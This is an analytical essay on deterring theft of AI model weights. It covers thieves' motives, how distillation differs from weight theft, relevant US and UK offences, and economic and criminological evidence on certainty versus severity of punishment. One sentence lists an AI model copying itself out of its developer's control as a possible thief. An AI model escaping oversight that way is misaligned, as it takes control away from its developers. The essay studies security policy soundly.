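# Certainty versus severity of punishment in deterring the theft of AI model weights

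## What is stolen, who might steal it and what the law threatens

Deterrence means preventing an offence by making people fear the consequences. Criminologists distinguish the certainty of punishment from its severity, and have long found that people respond more to certainty. Their evidence comes mostly from ordinary crime. The theft of an advanced AI model is more unusual because the owner may not notice that a copy has been taken, investigators may never learn who took it, and the thief may live where no court can reach him. Whether a longer sentence would deter him depends first on what he stands to gain and what he already risks.

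### What a copy gives the thief

A large AI model is stored as a set of files containing billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful answers, and the developer then stops changing them. RAND, an American research institute, describes weights as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone who has the files and enough suitable processors can run the model. Copying the files leaves the originals in place.

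Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights on machines they control and sell only the models' answers. Every question passes through the company, which can refuse it or ban the person who asks. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that "those safeguards are gone" when users hold the weights themselves. He was speaking of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, but someone who steals a closed model's weights also escapes the company's controls.

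Banerjee lists several motives for theft in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post. One is to use a model without safeguards, for weapons development or mass surveillance. Another is to get early access. If a laboratory's internal model speeds up its AI research fivefold, a country that steals the model may get a similar speed-up. A thief might also sell the files. Banerjee suggests that a government could pay $100 million or more, but then doubts it, because a buyer can wait if free open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Open-weight models may be close to that point. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has said that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models but beats some of them at particular tasks, according to CBS News. Much of the value of stolen weights is therefore a lead of some months, which the thief will usually have benefited from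 before any trial could begin.

The stolen files reveal the model's architecture (how its numbers fit together) but little about the training data or methods, so a thief can run the model without knowing how to build the next one. Banerjee sensibly cautions that an intruder who reached the weights has probably taken research secrets as well. The thief also needs computing power, which the files don't provide. Banerjee thinks that even a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the processors and the economies of scale. A shortage of computing power limits a commercial thief much more than an intelligence service, which may want to run the model for a few hundred of its own staff.

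### Distillation is a different act

Much of what American politicians called theft in 2026 was distillation, which does not involve taking a model's weights. The distiller sends the model a very large number of questions through the same service that ordinary customers use, then trains a second model to produce similar answers. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities but has different weights.

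In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese rivals of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). By September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cyber-defence agency CISA were warning of campaigns by six China-based firms against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Congress discussed distillation in the language of theft. Legislators asked about it at an April hearing on China's "campaign to steal America's AI edge", described in House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026)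 found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and recommended imposing consequences for "illicit extraction".

Distillation can be legitimate, and developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In a press release carried by Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, the House committees objected to distillation that uses fraudulent accounts or proxy networks, evades access controls, or breaches a company's terms of service.

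Deterring distillation is very different from deterring weight theft. A distiller has to use the victim's own service, so the victim has a log of the traffic and can count the accounts, whereas a weight thief may leave no such log. The law differs too, since a prosecutor would struggle to argue that an answer the company itself sent to a customer was secret. The 16 million exchanges are good evidence that Chinese firms want American capabilities, but they don't show how often anyone steals weights.

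### The public record

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights had leaked, however. In 2023 somebody put Meta's LLaMA model on a file-sharing network after Meta had given copies to approved researchers. The report's finding still appears to hold for the leading laboratories in late November 2026.

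The nearest thing to an exception is a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Later that month, intruders, possibly the same ones, got in through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Fireworks said the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a summary of the company's bulletin for the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) listed a few customers' unfinished model weights among the data the intruders reached. Criminals therefore do seem to have reached some weights in 2026, but the models were only partly trained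 and belonged to Fireworks' customers, and neither account mentions a frontier laboratory's model.

The intruders probably wanted access to AI models that they could resell, not the weights. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks described the attacks as part of a wave of what security researchers call LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators had seen fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day and, at some organisations, $1 million in total. Stolen access is a better business for criminals than stolen weights because it comes with computing power that the victim pays for.

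Someone can use a running model without authorisation and not obtain its weights, but a headline can make this look like theft of the model. A letter from the Office of Representative Latta, for example, cites an April 2026 Reuters report that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model.

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the top Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and for an account of their defences. According to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of Alper's Reuters report, Khanna warned that China could erase the American lead in AI with one click by stealing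 an advanced model's weights, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no reply to Khanna appears to be public.

Alper's summary was that few cases of weight theft are known, which is looser than the safety report's "none confirmed", and she named no case. Neither statement is much evidence of how often weights are stolen, because a company may fail to discover a theft or may keep quiet about it for commercial reasons. Criminologists can estimate a burglar's risk of arrest by dividing arrests by burglaries, but they have neither number for weight theft.

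### Three kinds of thief

What a threat of punishment can achieve depends on whom it is aimed at, and three kinds of thief cover most of the ground.

An employee acting for gain already has access. He wants money, a better job or a company of his own, like Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets. He also has a great deal to lose, because his salary and home are in the country whose courts would try him. American senators have also worried about employees who serve a foreign government. In April 2026 Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies how they guard against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals at the company have privileged access to weights (Axios, *Senators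 interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026).

A criminal hacker abroad, like the group behind the early October attack on Fireworks, breaks in from outside for money. Such a thief must find a buyer for the files or a way to use them, and will be arrested only if the local police cooperate or he travels to a country whose police will.

An operator working for a state steals as part of a job, with colleagues, equipment and time. The state wants to use the model itself and has no need to sell it. The state also has good reason to keep its operators out of foreign courts.

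These kinds of thief overlap, because an employee or a hacker may sell to a state. Banerjee lists two other possible thieves: an activist who would publish the weights on principle, and an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's control. The activist faces similar risks to the employee or the hacker, but criminal law does not apply to the model.

### What a prosecutor must prove

American prosecutors would rely mainly on three federal offences, none of which Congress wrote with AI in mind. Two of them protect trade secrets. For either, the prosecutor must show that the weights were a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received them without authorisation. Weights are a trade secret only if their owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret and they had economic value because others did not have them. Careless security at a laboratory could therefore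 weaken the case.

Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) requires proof that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which is easy to show for a commercial AI model. Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) does not require a commercial motive, but the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. Under both sections, attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalty as the completed crime.

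To prove computer fraud (18 U.S.C. 1030), the prosecutor must show that the defendant intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access he had, and obtained information. The information need not be secret. The offence covers theft by a hacker more clearly than theft by an employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds his access only by entering parts of a system that are closed to him, so an engineer whose job includes handling the weights might not be committing this offence if he copies them for a buyer.

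In the United Kingdom, section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain a trade secret without authorisation for a foreign power or with the intention of benefiting one. The offence covers defendants who ought to have known that the act was unauthorised, even if they did not know. But Britain has no general counterpart to the American offence of trade-secret theft. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), which concerned a student who obtained an examination paper, the court held that confidential information is not property that a person can steal. If a thief sold weights to a private rival, a British prosecutor would have to charge the thief with computer misuse or fraud instead.

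| Offence | Longest prison term per count, first offence | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| US economic espionage (1831) | 15 years | $5 million for a person; for an organisation, $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
| US theft of trade secrets (1832) | 10 years | Normally $250,000 for a person, or twice the gain or loss; for an organisation, $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
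| US computer fraud (1030), obtaining information | 1 year; 5 years if done for gain, to further another crime or for information worth over $5,000 | For the five-year offence, normally $250,000 for a person, or twice the gain or loss |
| UK trade secrets for a foreign power (National Security Act, section 2) | 14 years | No limit |
| UK unauthorised access (Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 1) | 2 years | No limit |

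### Certainty, severity and swiftness

Severity is the size of the punishment, and the table lists the maximum. Certainty is the probability that an offender is punished at all, although most research measures only the probability of being caught. Swiftness is how soon the punishment follows the offence.

The distinction between certainty and severity goes back to Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese jurist, whose *On Crimes and Punishments* appeared in 1764. Beccaria argued that a moderate punishment that is certain makes a stronger impression than the fear of a terrible one that leaves some hope of escape. He thought people put a remote evil out of their minds, however dreadful it is. He also wanted punishment to be prompt, because the sooner it follows the crime, the more firmly people connect the two.

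The expected punishment for a crime is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 1 per cent chance of serving 15 years. His expected punishment is 0.15 years, or about 55 days. Doubling the sentence to 30 years raises it to 110 days, and so does doubling the chance to 2 per cent. A thief who considered only the expected punishment would fear both changes equally, but if Beccaria was right, real people fear the doubled chance more.

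There are three positions on weight theft, depending on how one answers him. The first is to punish harder, on the ground that when few thieves face trial, sentences must be heavy enough to make up for the many who escape. The second is to catch more thieves, because a person who expects to get away with it gives little thought to the length of the sentence. The third is to stop relying on punishment for the most capable thieves, whose governments protect them, and focus on denial, which means making the theft fail or require too many resources, whatever the legal penalty.

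## The case for heavier punishment

The economic case for heavier punishment comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which argues that a person offends if he expects to do better by offending than by spending his time and money on something else. A thief who cares only about averages compares his gain with the expected punishment, which is the probability of punishment, p, multiplied by its size, S. A government that cannot raise p can therefore raise S instead. In *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, Mendes (2004) recounts that the economist Gordon Tullock asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a 1-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten years.

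### Why severity looks cheap

Becker wanted to minimise the total cost of crime, including the harm offenders do and the expense of catching, convicting and punishing them. Suppose there are 100 thefts a year, and courts convict ten thieves and imprison each for five years. The state pays for 50 years of imprisonment, and the expected sentence per theft is half a year. If courts convict only five thieves but imprison each for ten years, both figures stay the same, but police and prosecutors have half as many cases to prove. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the expected sentence, p × S, the cheapest policy is to let p fall close to zero and make S very large. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders so harshly and caught so few.

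Lengthening sentences instead of convicting more thieves could save more money for weight theft than for burglary. Convicting more weight thieves would require laboratories to record who accesses the files, investigators to trace copies, and foreign police to make arrests, whereas Congress can lengthen a sentence by amending a line of the criminal code.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be. Becker accepted this only where something outside the government's control fixes the chance of punishment. A government that can choose both certainty and severity should often raise both for a more harmful crime. American officials can do little about the chance that police in a hostile country will arrest a hacker, so Bentham's rule fits weight theft better than most crimes.

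However, raising S may reduce p. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the penalty seems too high. He also pointed out that people with high earnings (a group that includes well-paid engineers) have more reason to spend money on planning, lawyers and appeals when they face prison, because they would lose more income there.

### From fines to prison

Becker preferred fines to prison wherever offenders can pay, because a fine moves money from the offender to everyone else, while prison uses up guards' labor, buildings and the prisoner's working years. If the state could convict every offender at no cost, the best fine would equal the harm done. People would then offend only if they gained more than others lost.

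In practice some offenders escape. If the state punishes a fraction p of them with a fine F, the average fine per offence is p × F. For that average to equal the harm H:

p × F = H, and therefore F = H / p

Becker observed that the chance that an offender escapes liability justifies making some defendants pay triple damages. By this reasoning, triple damages are the right amount when one offender in three pays.

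Suppose a theft of weights does $1 billion of harm and the thief has a 5 per cent chance of punishment. The fine should be $1 billion divided by 0.05, which is $20 billion. No individual and few companies could pay that. Under the American limit of three times the secret's value, an organisation that stole weights worth $1 billion would pay at most $3 billion. With a 5 per cent chance of punishment, its expected fine would be at most $150 million.

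A fine smaller than the victim's loss might be enough to deter theft, because a thief usually gains much less than his victim loses. If an engineer expects to sell the weights for $10 million and has a 5% chance of being fined, any fine above $200 million would make the theft lose him money on average. But he cannot pay $200 million, and once a fine exceeds everything he owns, increasing it does not deter him more.

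Becker therefore accepted prison for offences whose harm exceeds what the offender can pay. Prison costs a high earner more than a low earner, since he gives up more pay. Suppose the engineer would pay $2 million to avoid each year in prison, counting both his lost salary and his lost freedom. The table shows how likely punishment must be before the expected cost of the sentence exceeds a gain of $10 million. It leaves out the damage to his career and any dislike of risk.

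| Sentence | Cost to the engineer | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $20 million | 50% |
| 15 years | $30 million | 33% |
| 30 years | $60 million | 17% |
| Life (50 more years) | $100 million | 10% |

A fine can in principle be raised without limit, but a prison sentence can't last longer than the prisoner's life. If the chance of punishment is 5 per cent, even a life sentence gives this engineer an expected loss of only $5 million, half of what he hopes to gain. Severity can make up for a 20 or 30 per cent chance of punishment, but not for a 1 or 2 per cent chance, unless the thief is unusually afraid of prison.

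### Who fears a longer sentence more

Some people are unusually afraid of it. Becker asked what would have to be true of offenders for certainty to deter them more than severity. Let Y be the offender's income if he escapes, including his gain from the crime, and let S be the punishment expressed in money. U is the satisfaction, or utility, that he gets from a given income. His expected utility from the crime is:

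p × U(Y − S) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

If p rises by 1 per cent, expected utility falls by 1 per cent of p × [U(Y) − U(Y − S)]. If S rises by 1 per cent instead, it falls by about 1 per cent of p × S × U′(Y − S), where U′ is the value of one more dollar. Dividing both by p × S shows that certainty has the larger effect when:

[U(Y) − U(Y − S)] / S > U′(Y − S)

The left side is the average value of each dollar the punishment takes away. The right side is the value of a dollar to someone who has already lost S. The average can be higher only if dollars become more valuable to a person as he gets richer. Economists say that such a person prefers risk, because he would rather gamble than take the gamble's average payoff for certain. A cautious person values each extra dollar less than the one before, so the last part of a punishment hurts him most, and he responds more to severity than to certainty.

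Suppose a cautious engineer's utility is the square root of his wealth in millions of dollars. He will have $4 million if he escapes and $1 million if a court convicts him, and the chance of conviction is 10 per cent. His expected utility is 1.900. Raising the chance to 11 per cent lowers it to 1.890, while raising the punishment from $3 million to $3.3 million lowers it to 1.884. Both changes raise his average loss to $330,000, but the heavier punishment reduces his expected utility about 1.6 times as much. For a gambler whose utility is the square of his wealth, the higher chance of conviction has about three times the effect of the heavier punishment.

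Becker cited early estimates for seven American felonies, including robbery, burglary and car theft, in which certainty usually had the larger effect. By his reasoning, the people who commit those crimes like risk. An engineer with a large salary, a mortgage and shares in his employer probably doesn't, and this is the best reason to think the usual finding about certainty may not apply to him.

I would be a mistake to rely on it too heavily, though.

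The few engineers who do steal are likely to be less cautious than their colleagues. A convicted engineer also loses his career and reputation, however long his sentence, and Mendes lists shame and stigma among the reasons certainty and severity might differ in their effects. Suppose $2 million of the cautious engineer's $3 million loss is his career and $1 million is prison. A sentence 10 per cent longer then raises his loss to $3.1 million and lowers his expected utility to 1.895, half the effect of raising the chance of conviction. Longer sentences therefore matter less to an engineer who loses more by conviction alone, even if he hates risk.

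### Testing the two together

Much of the evidence that severity matters little comes from comparisons of crime rates between places. Mendes and McDonald (2001), in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, argued that many researchers had done these comparisons wrongly by adding together the effects of the chance of arrest, the chance that an arrest leads to conviction, and the length of the sentence. In deterrence theory, a criminal multiplies the three. If the chances are 40 and 50 per cent and the sentence is ten years, he expects two years in prison, and if any of the three is zero, he expects none. Adding the effects assumes that an extra year in prison deters equally well whether courts convict half of all thieves or almost none.

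Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 analyses in 33 published studies. Researchers who added the effects of certainty and severity almost never found that longer sentences reduced crime. Of the analyses that multiplied the two effects, 15 found an effect of severity and nine did not.

Mendes and McDonald also reworked figures from 1970 for robbery, burglary and larceny (theft without force or a break-in) in just over 30 American states. Decker and Kohfeld had earlier found no effect of sentence length in the same figures. The expected time in prison was about 1.8 months for robbery, six days for burglary and three days for larceny. All three crimes were rarer in states where the expected time was longer. When Mendes and McDonald gave arrest, conviction and sentence length separate weights in an equation that multiplied them together, longer sentences went with less robbery and burglary, but not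 with less larceny.

The survey is a good reason to distrust a flat claim that severity has no effect. The reworked figures are less persuasive. Expected time in prison includes the chance of conviction, so certainty alone could produce the link with crime. The equation with separate weights is a better test, and it showed no effect of severity on larceny, the most similar of the three crimes to copying a file. Longer sentences also reduce crime by keeping thieves locked up, even if they deter nobody.

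Mendes later argued that certainty may appear to deter more than severity only because of how the rates are calculated. Researchers divide arrests by offences to get the arrest rate, and offences by population to get the crime rate. If the police record more offences with the same number of arrests, the crime rate rises and the arrest rate falls, so arrests appear to deter more than they do. In the robbery figures, a 1 per cent higher arrest rate went with 1.9 per cent less crime, while 1 per cent more time served went with 0.7 per cent less. When she replaced the rates with raw numbers, only time served still had a statistically significant deterrent effect.

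Her warning about the arrest rate is sound, but her correction has a similar problem. It uses the number of offences to help predict the offence rate, which leaves little for arrests to explain. She also used the same 1970 figures, so her result does not independently support the earlier one. She wanted governments to strike a balance rather than rely on severity alone, which puts the burden of deterrence on the few people whom courts convict.

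Lengthening prison sentences to deter weight theft adds little to the expected punishment when few thieves are punished. The expected punishment is the sentence multiplied by the probability of receiving it, so an extra year in prison adds six months if courts punish half of all thieves, but less than four days if they punish one in a hundred.

### Who is asking for heavier penalties

American politicians who want heavier penalties have mostly focused on distillation. In April 2026 the House select committee on China wanted the Commerce Department to treat "model extraction", meaning distillation without permission, as industrial espionage, with "penalties severe enough to deter Beijing's theft of American innovation", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The committee recommended referring such cases to the Justice Department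 for possible prosecution. It also wanted the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed foreign organisations. The Trump administration promised its own crackdown on foreign companies that exploit American models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026).

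Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. In June Huizenga offered the text again as an amendment to another bill. The act does not appear to have become law, since Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

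Despite its title, the bill sets penalties for distillation. The June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), defines a model extraction attack as querying a closed model without permission in order to build or improve another one. Copying the files involves no queries, so it falls outside this definition. The text mentions weights in a statement of Congress's general concerns and in its definition of a closed model. The Commerce Department would publish a list of attackers, and officials would decide whether to put them on the Entity List. The president could also freeze their American assets. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, emphasised the same measures. These measures could hurt a Chinese company without a trial, but they would not lengthen the sentence of an employee who copied weights.

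A newer bipartisan bill also concerns distillation, but it relies mainly on federal guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Prosecutors have argued for severity in cases closer to weight theft. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, took more than 14,000 files before leaving to start his own company, which Uber later bought. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts of trade-secret theft, and he pleaded guilty to one. At his sentencing in 2020, prosecutor Katherine Wawrzyniak said that deterrence should play an outsized role in an industry full of hubris and greed, Courthouse News reported. Levandowski's lawyers asked for a year of home confinement. Judge William Alsup replied that most engineers in Levandowski's position would risk that penalty. He sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in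 prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution.

Alsup's reasoning is plausible when applied to someone who hopes to make millions from a new company. But he was comparing prison with home confinement. A person can agree with him that some prison time is necessary and still doubt that ten years would deter many engineers who would not be deterred by 18 months.

### Reasons other than deterrence

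A heavy sentence may be justified even if it deters nobody. Alsup said that people who deserve prison should go there, and Wawrzyniak objected to one system of justice for the well-to-do and another for everyone else. On this view, a thief who knowingly endangers many people deserves a long sentence. A sentence can also express public condemnation, as when Alsup ordered Levandowski to give speeches entitled "Why I Went to Federal Prison".

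However, Becker's rule fits badly with the principle that offenders should be punished only as much as they deserve. Dividing the harm by p means that the one thief in twenty who faces punishment is also punished for the nineteen who escape, and he does not deserve more because the police failed to find them. In a later lecture, Becker said that the state should also consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people. That risk is serious when investigators are unsure who copied a file, and longer sentences make each wrongful conviction worse.

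Prison also stops offenders from committing more crimes while they are inside. This is a better reason to imprison a criminal hacker, who could otherwise attack another laboratory, than an employee, whom no laboratory would trust with its weights again. In either case, the buyer can keep using the stolen weights while the thief is in prison.

### When a small theft already carries the maximum

If a small theft already carries the maximum penalty, a thief faces no extra punishment for a larger one. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the deterrent effect of the difference between penalties. The classic treatment is George Stigler's essay on the optimum enforcement of laws, in Becker and Landes' *Essays in the economics of crime and punishment* (1974). Becker also recognised that offenders choose between crimes partly by comparing the penalties.

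An employee who has copied some confidential training code may be deciding whether to take the weights as well. If the code alone carries three years in prison, the weights carry 15, and the chance of punishment is 5 per cent, taking the weights adds about seven months to his expected sentence. If Congress sets 15 years for both, taking the weights adds nothing to it. The same problem arises after the copying, when a thief who has not yet sold the files can still delete them, sell them to one buyer or publish them for everyone. If the sentence is the same in each case, it gives him no reason to stop.

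American law already has some of this flatness. The ten-year maximum for stealing trade secrets applies to both customer lists and frontier models, and to attempts as well as completed thefts. Judges can still give the worse offender a longer term within the maximum, and prosecutors can charge him with more counts. Marginal deterrence is therefore an argument against raising penalties for every kind of trade-secret theft. But it supports a higher maximum for stealing the weights of the most capable models, and a still higher one for passing them on, provided the penalties for lesser thefts stay the same.

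## The case for raising the chance of being caught

Criminologists have a good deal of evidence that catching more offenders deters crime better than lengthening their sentences. The finding is narrower than people usually describe it, and the difference matters for weight theft.

### Caught, convicted or imprisoned

Suppose the police catch 20 per cent of weight thieves, prosecutors charge half of those caught, courts convict 80 per cent of those charged, and judges imprison three-quarters of those convicted. A thief's chance of going to prison is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 6 per cent. Congress could raise it to 8 per cent by making prison mandatory after conviction, and the police could do the same by catching about 27 per cent of thieves. The two changes should deter a thief equally if he thinks only about prison.

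In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin argues that the evidence supports only raising the chance of being caught. Nearly all the researchers who found an effect of certainty had measured that chance. Nagin therefore restated Beccaria's principle to say that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the legal consequences. He found nothing in the research on policing to show that mandatory prison after arrest deters anyone.

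The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Justice Department, went further in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a guide for legislators based on Nagin's work. It said there is no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. Durlauf and Nagin had pointed out in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (2009) that few researchers have studied the stages after arrest. The lack of evidence therefore does not mean that researchers looked for an effect and found none. A higher conviction rate may well deter thieves, but the claim is largely untested.

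The research on apprehension concerns people whom the police could reach, so it is much better evidence about an employee than about a hacker abroad. The police usually arrest an ordinary offender soon after identifying him, but investigators of a weight theft may identify a hacker whom the local police will not arrest.

### Why distant years count for little

One reason that long sentences deter less than their length suggests is impatience. Most people care less about a cost the further off it is, and the last years of a 20-year sentence are very far off. Economists measure impatience by a discount rate, r. A person with a rate of 5 per cent a year gives a cost about 5 per cent less weight for each year he has to wait for it. If he counts each year in prison as equally unpleasant while he lives through it, the felt cost of a sentence of T years, measured in years of prison served today,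 is:

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The table gives the result for a patient person and an impatient one.

| Sentence | Felt cost at a rate of 5% | Felt cost at a rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 20 years | 12.6 years | 4.9 years |
| Life (50 more years) | 18.4 years | 5.0 years |

Doubling the sentence from 10 to 20 years makes it feel 61 per cent more severe to the patient person but only 14 per cent more severe to the impatient one. Doubling the chance of capture doubles the expected severity for both. If the chance of serving the ten years is 5 per cent, the impatient person would fear a rise to 5.7 per cent as much as an extra ten years. For the patient person, the chance would have to rise to 8 per cent.

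The engineer from Becker's model, who hoped to gain $10 million and would pay $2 million to avoid each year in prison, now looks harder to deter. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, no sentence feels longer to him than five years, which he would pay $10 million to avoid. So if prison were the only penalty, even a certain life sentence would not outweigh his gain.

However, a discount rate of 20 per cent is probably too high for most engineers at an AI laboratory, who spent years at university to earn more later. At 5 per cent, doubling a ten-year sentence still adds a good deal to its deterrent effect. The argument from impatience, though strong for the young men who commit most street crime, is therefore weaker for well-paid employees.

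Impatience also makes swiftness valuable. If prison begins D years after the theft, the felt length of the sentence is multiplied by e^(−rD). Suppose a faster investigation sends a thief to prison two years after he copied the files instead of four. For the impatient thief, a ten-year sentence then feels like 2.9 years instead of 1.9, a rise of 49 per cent, which is far more than doubling the sentence would add. For the patient thief, the rise is only about 11 per cent. Nagin is cautious about swiftness even in theory, because some people would rather get a punishment over with than wait for it.

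### What offenders know

A thief can respond only to the punishment he expects, which may differ from the one in the criminal code. According to NIJ, severe laws fail partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A new law may also have little effect on the sentences courts impose. Durlauf and Nagin describe studies by Colin Loftin, David McDowall and colleagues of laws that added prison time for using a gun in a robbery or other crime. These researchers mostly found no fall in gun use, but they also found that courts had not lengthened the sentences gun users received.

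Knowing that a penalty has become harsher doesn't always deter people. In most American states, an offender who turns 18 moves from the juvenile courts to the harsher adult ones. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey to show that young men, on average, raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points when they became subject to the adult courts. Nagin reports that she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

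An engineer is more likely than a car thief to look up the law, so ignorance of the penalties is a weaker objection to making them heavy for weight theft. But he could still badly misjudge the chance of being caught, because he may only be guessing which of his actions the company records.

In surveys, people who think they are likely to be caught report committing fewer crimes, or intending fewer. This suggests that the perceived risk deters crime, but the crimes may instead explain the beliefs, since someone who has stolen several times without trouble will naturally come to think the risk is low. Either way, a laboratory that secretly records every copy made of its weights may catch a thief, but the records will deter him only if he knows or suspects they exist.

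### What exposure costs

An engineer who steals model weights may lose his career and reputation as soon as investigators identify him, before any court convicts him. Kirk Williams and Richard Hawkins called the deterrent effect of such losses the "fear of arrest". Nagin thinks these informal losses may be far larger than the legal penalties and offers them as an explanation of why certainty deters more than severity.

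The point can be put in a formula. Let q be the chance that investigators identify the thief, K the value of the career he loses when they do, c the chance that prison follows, and S the felt cost of the prison sentence. His expected cost is:

q × (K + c × S)

Suppose the engineer has a 10 per cent chance of being identified. If identified, he would lose $6 million in future earnings and face a 50 per cent chance of ten years in prison, and he counts each felt year as a $2 million loss. The table shows the effect of doubling each of the three things the authorities can influence, one at a time.

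| Change | Expected cost to a patient engineer (5%) | Expected cost to an impatient engineer (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.39 million | $1.03 million |
| Sentence rises from 10 to 20 years | $1.86 million | $1.09 million |
| Chance of prison after identification rises from 50% to 100% | $2.17 million | $1.46 million |
| Chance of identification rises from 10% to 20% | $2.77 million | $2.06 million |

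Raising the chance of identification has the largest effect because the thief suffers the other losses only if identified. This matches Nagin's refined principle, with the effect of conviction falling between those of identification and severity. The ranking holds for someone who cares about average losses, but Becker showed that a strong dislike of risk increases the relative effect of severity. None of the changes would deter this engineer from a theft worth $10 million, because a 20 per cent chance of identification is still too low.

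The $6 million is at risk only if other employers find out about the theft. A company that quietly dismisses a thief, perhaps to avoid alarming its investors, spares him much of the informal cost. A hacker in a country where people don't disapprove of hacking has little reputation to lose, so K may be close to zero for him.

### Police on the street

Researchers cannot compare cities to learn whether police deter crime, because cities with more crime hire more police. In 18 of 22 papers covered by a 1988 survey, researchers had found either no link between police and crime or more crime where there were more police. Later researchers therefore looked for places where police numbers changed for reasons unrelated to crime.

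The best-known case followed the July 1994 bombing of the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, which killed 85 people. A week later the Argentine government posted police around the clock at Jewish and Muslim institutions. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, counted car thefts on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods. Thirty-seven of those blocks contained a guarded building, and thefts on them fell by 75 per cent relative to thefts on blocks further away. The researchers found no fall on blocks one or two streets from a guarded block.

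This pattern looks like deterrence rather than incapacitation (preventing crime by locking up offenders). If the police had simply arrested more car thieves, thefts should have fallen across the whole neighbourhood. But Di Tella and Schargrodsky acknowledged that thieves might have moved elsewhere in ways the study could not measure.

Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, re-examined the data on car thefts around guarded buildings and found signs that thieves had moved to nearby blocks. They also noted that the government had banned parking outside the guarded buildings, which left fewer cars there to steal. They separated unguarded blocks near a guarded building from those further away, then compared 21 guarded blocks with others that had the same history of thefts. They found no significant difference between guarded and distant blocks, but thefts on nearby blocks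 rose by about 0.06 per block each month. The sample was small, and they did not claim to have settled the matter.

Their objection is serious enough to make the 75 per cent figure unreliable. If thieves did move round the corner, they were responding to the chance of being caught, but the guards displaced thefts more than they prevented them. The same could happen with AI models. A thief who wants a frontier model needs only one, and several laboratories have comparable models. Better monitoring at one company would protect it but might send the thief to another.

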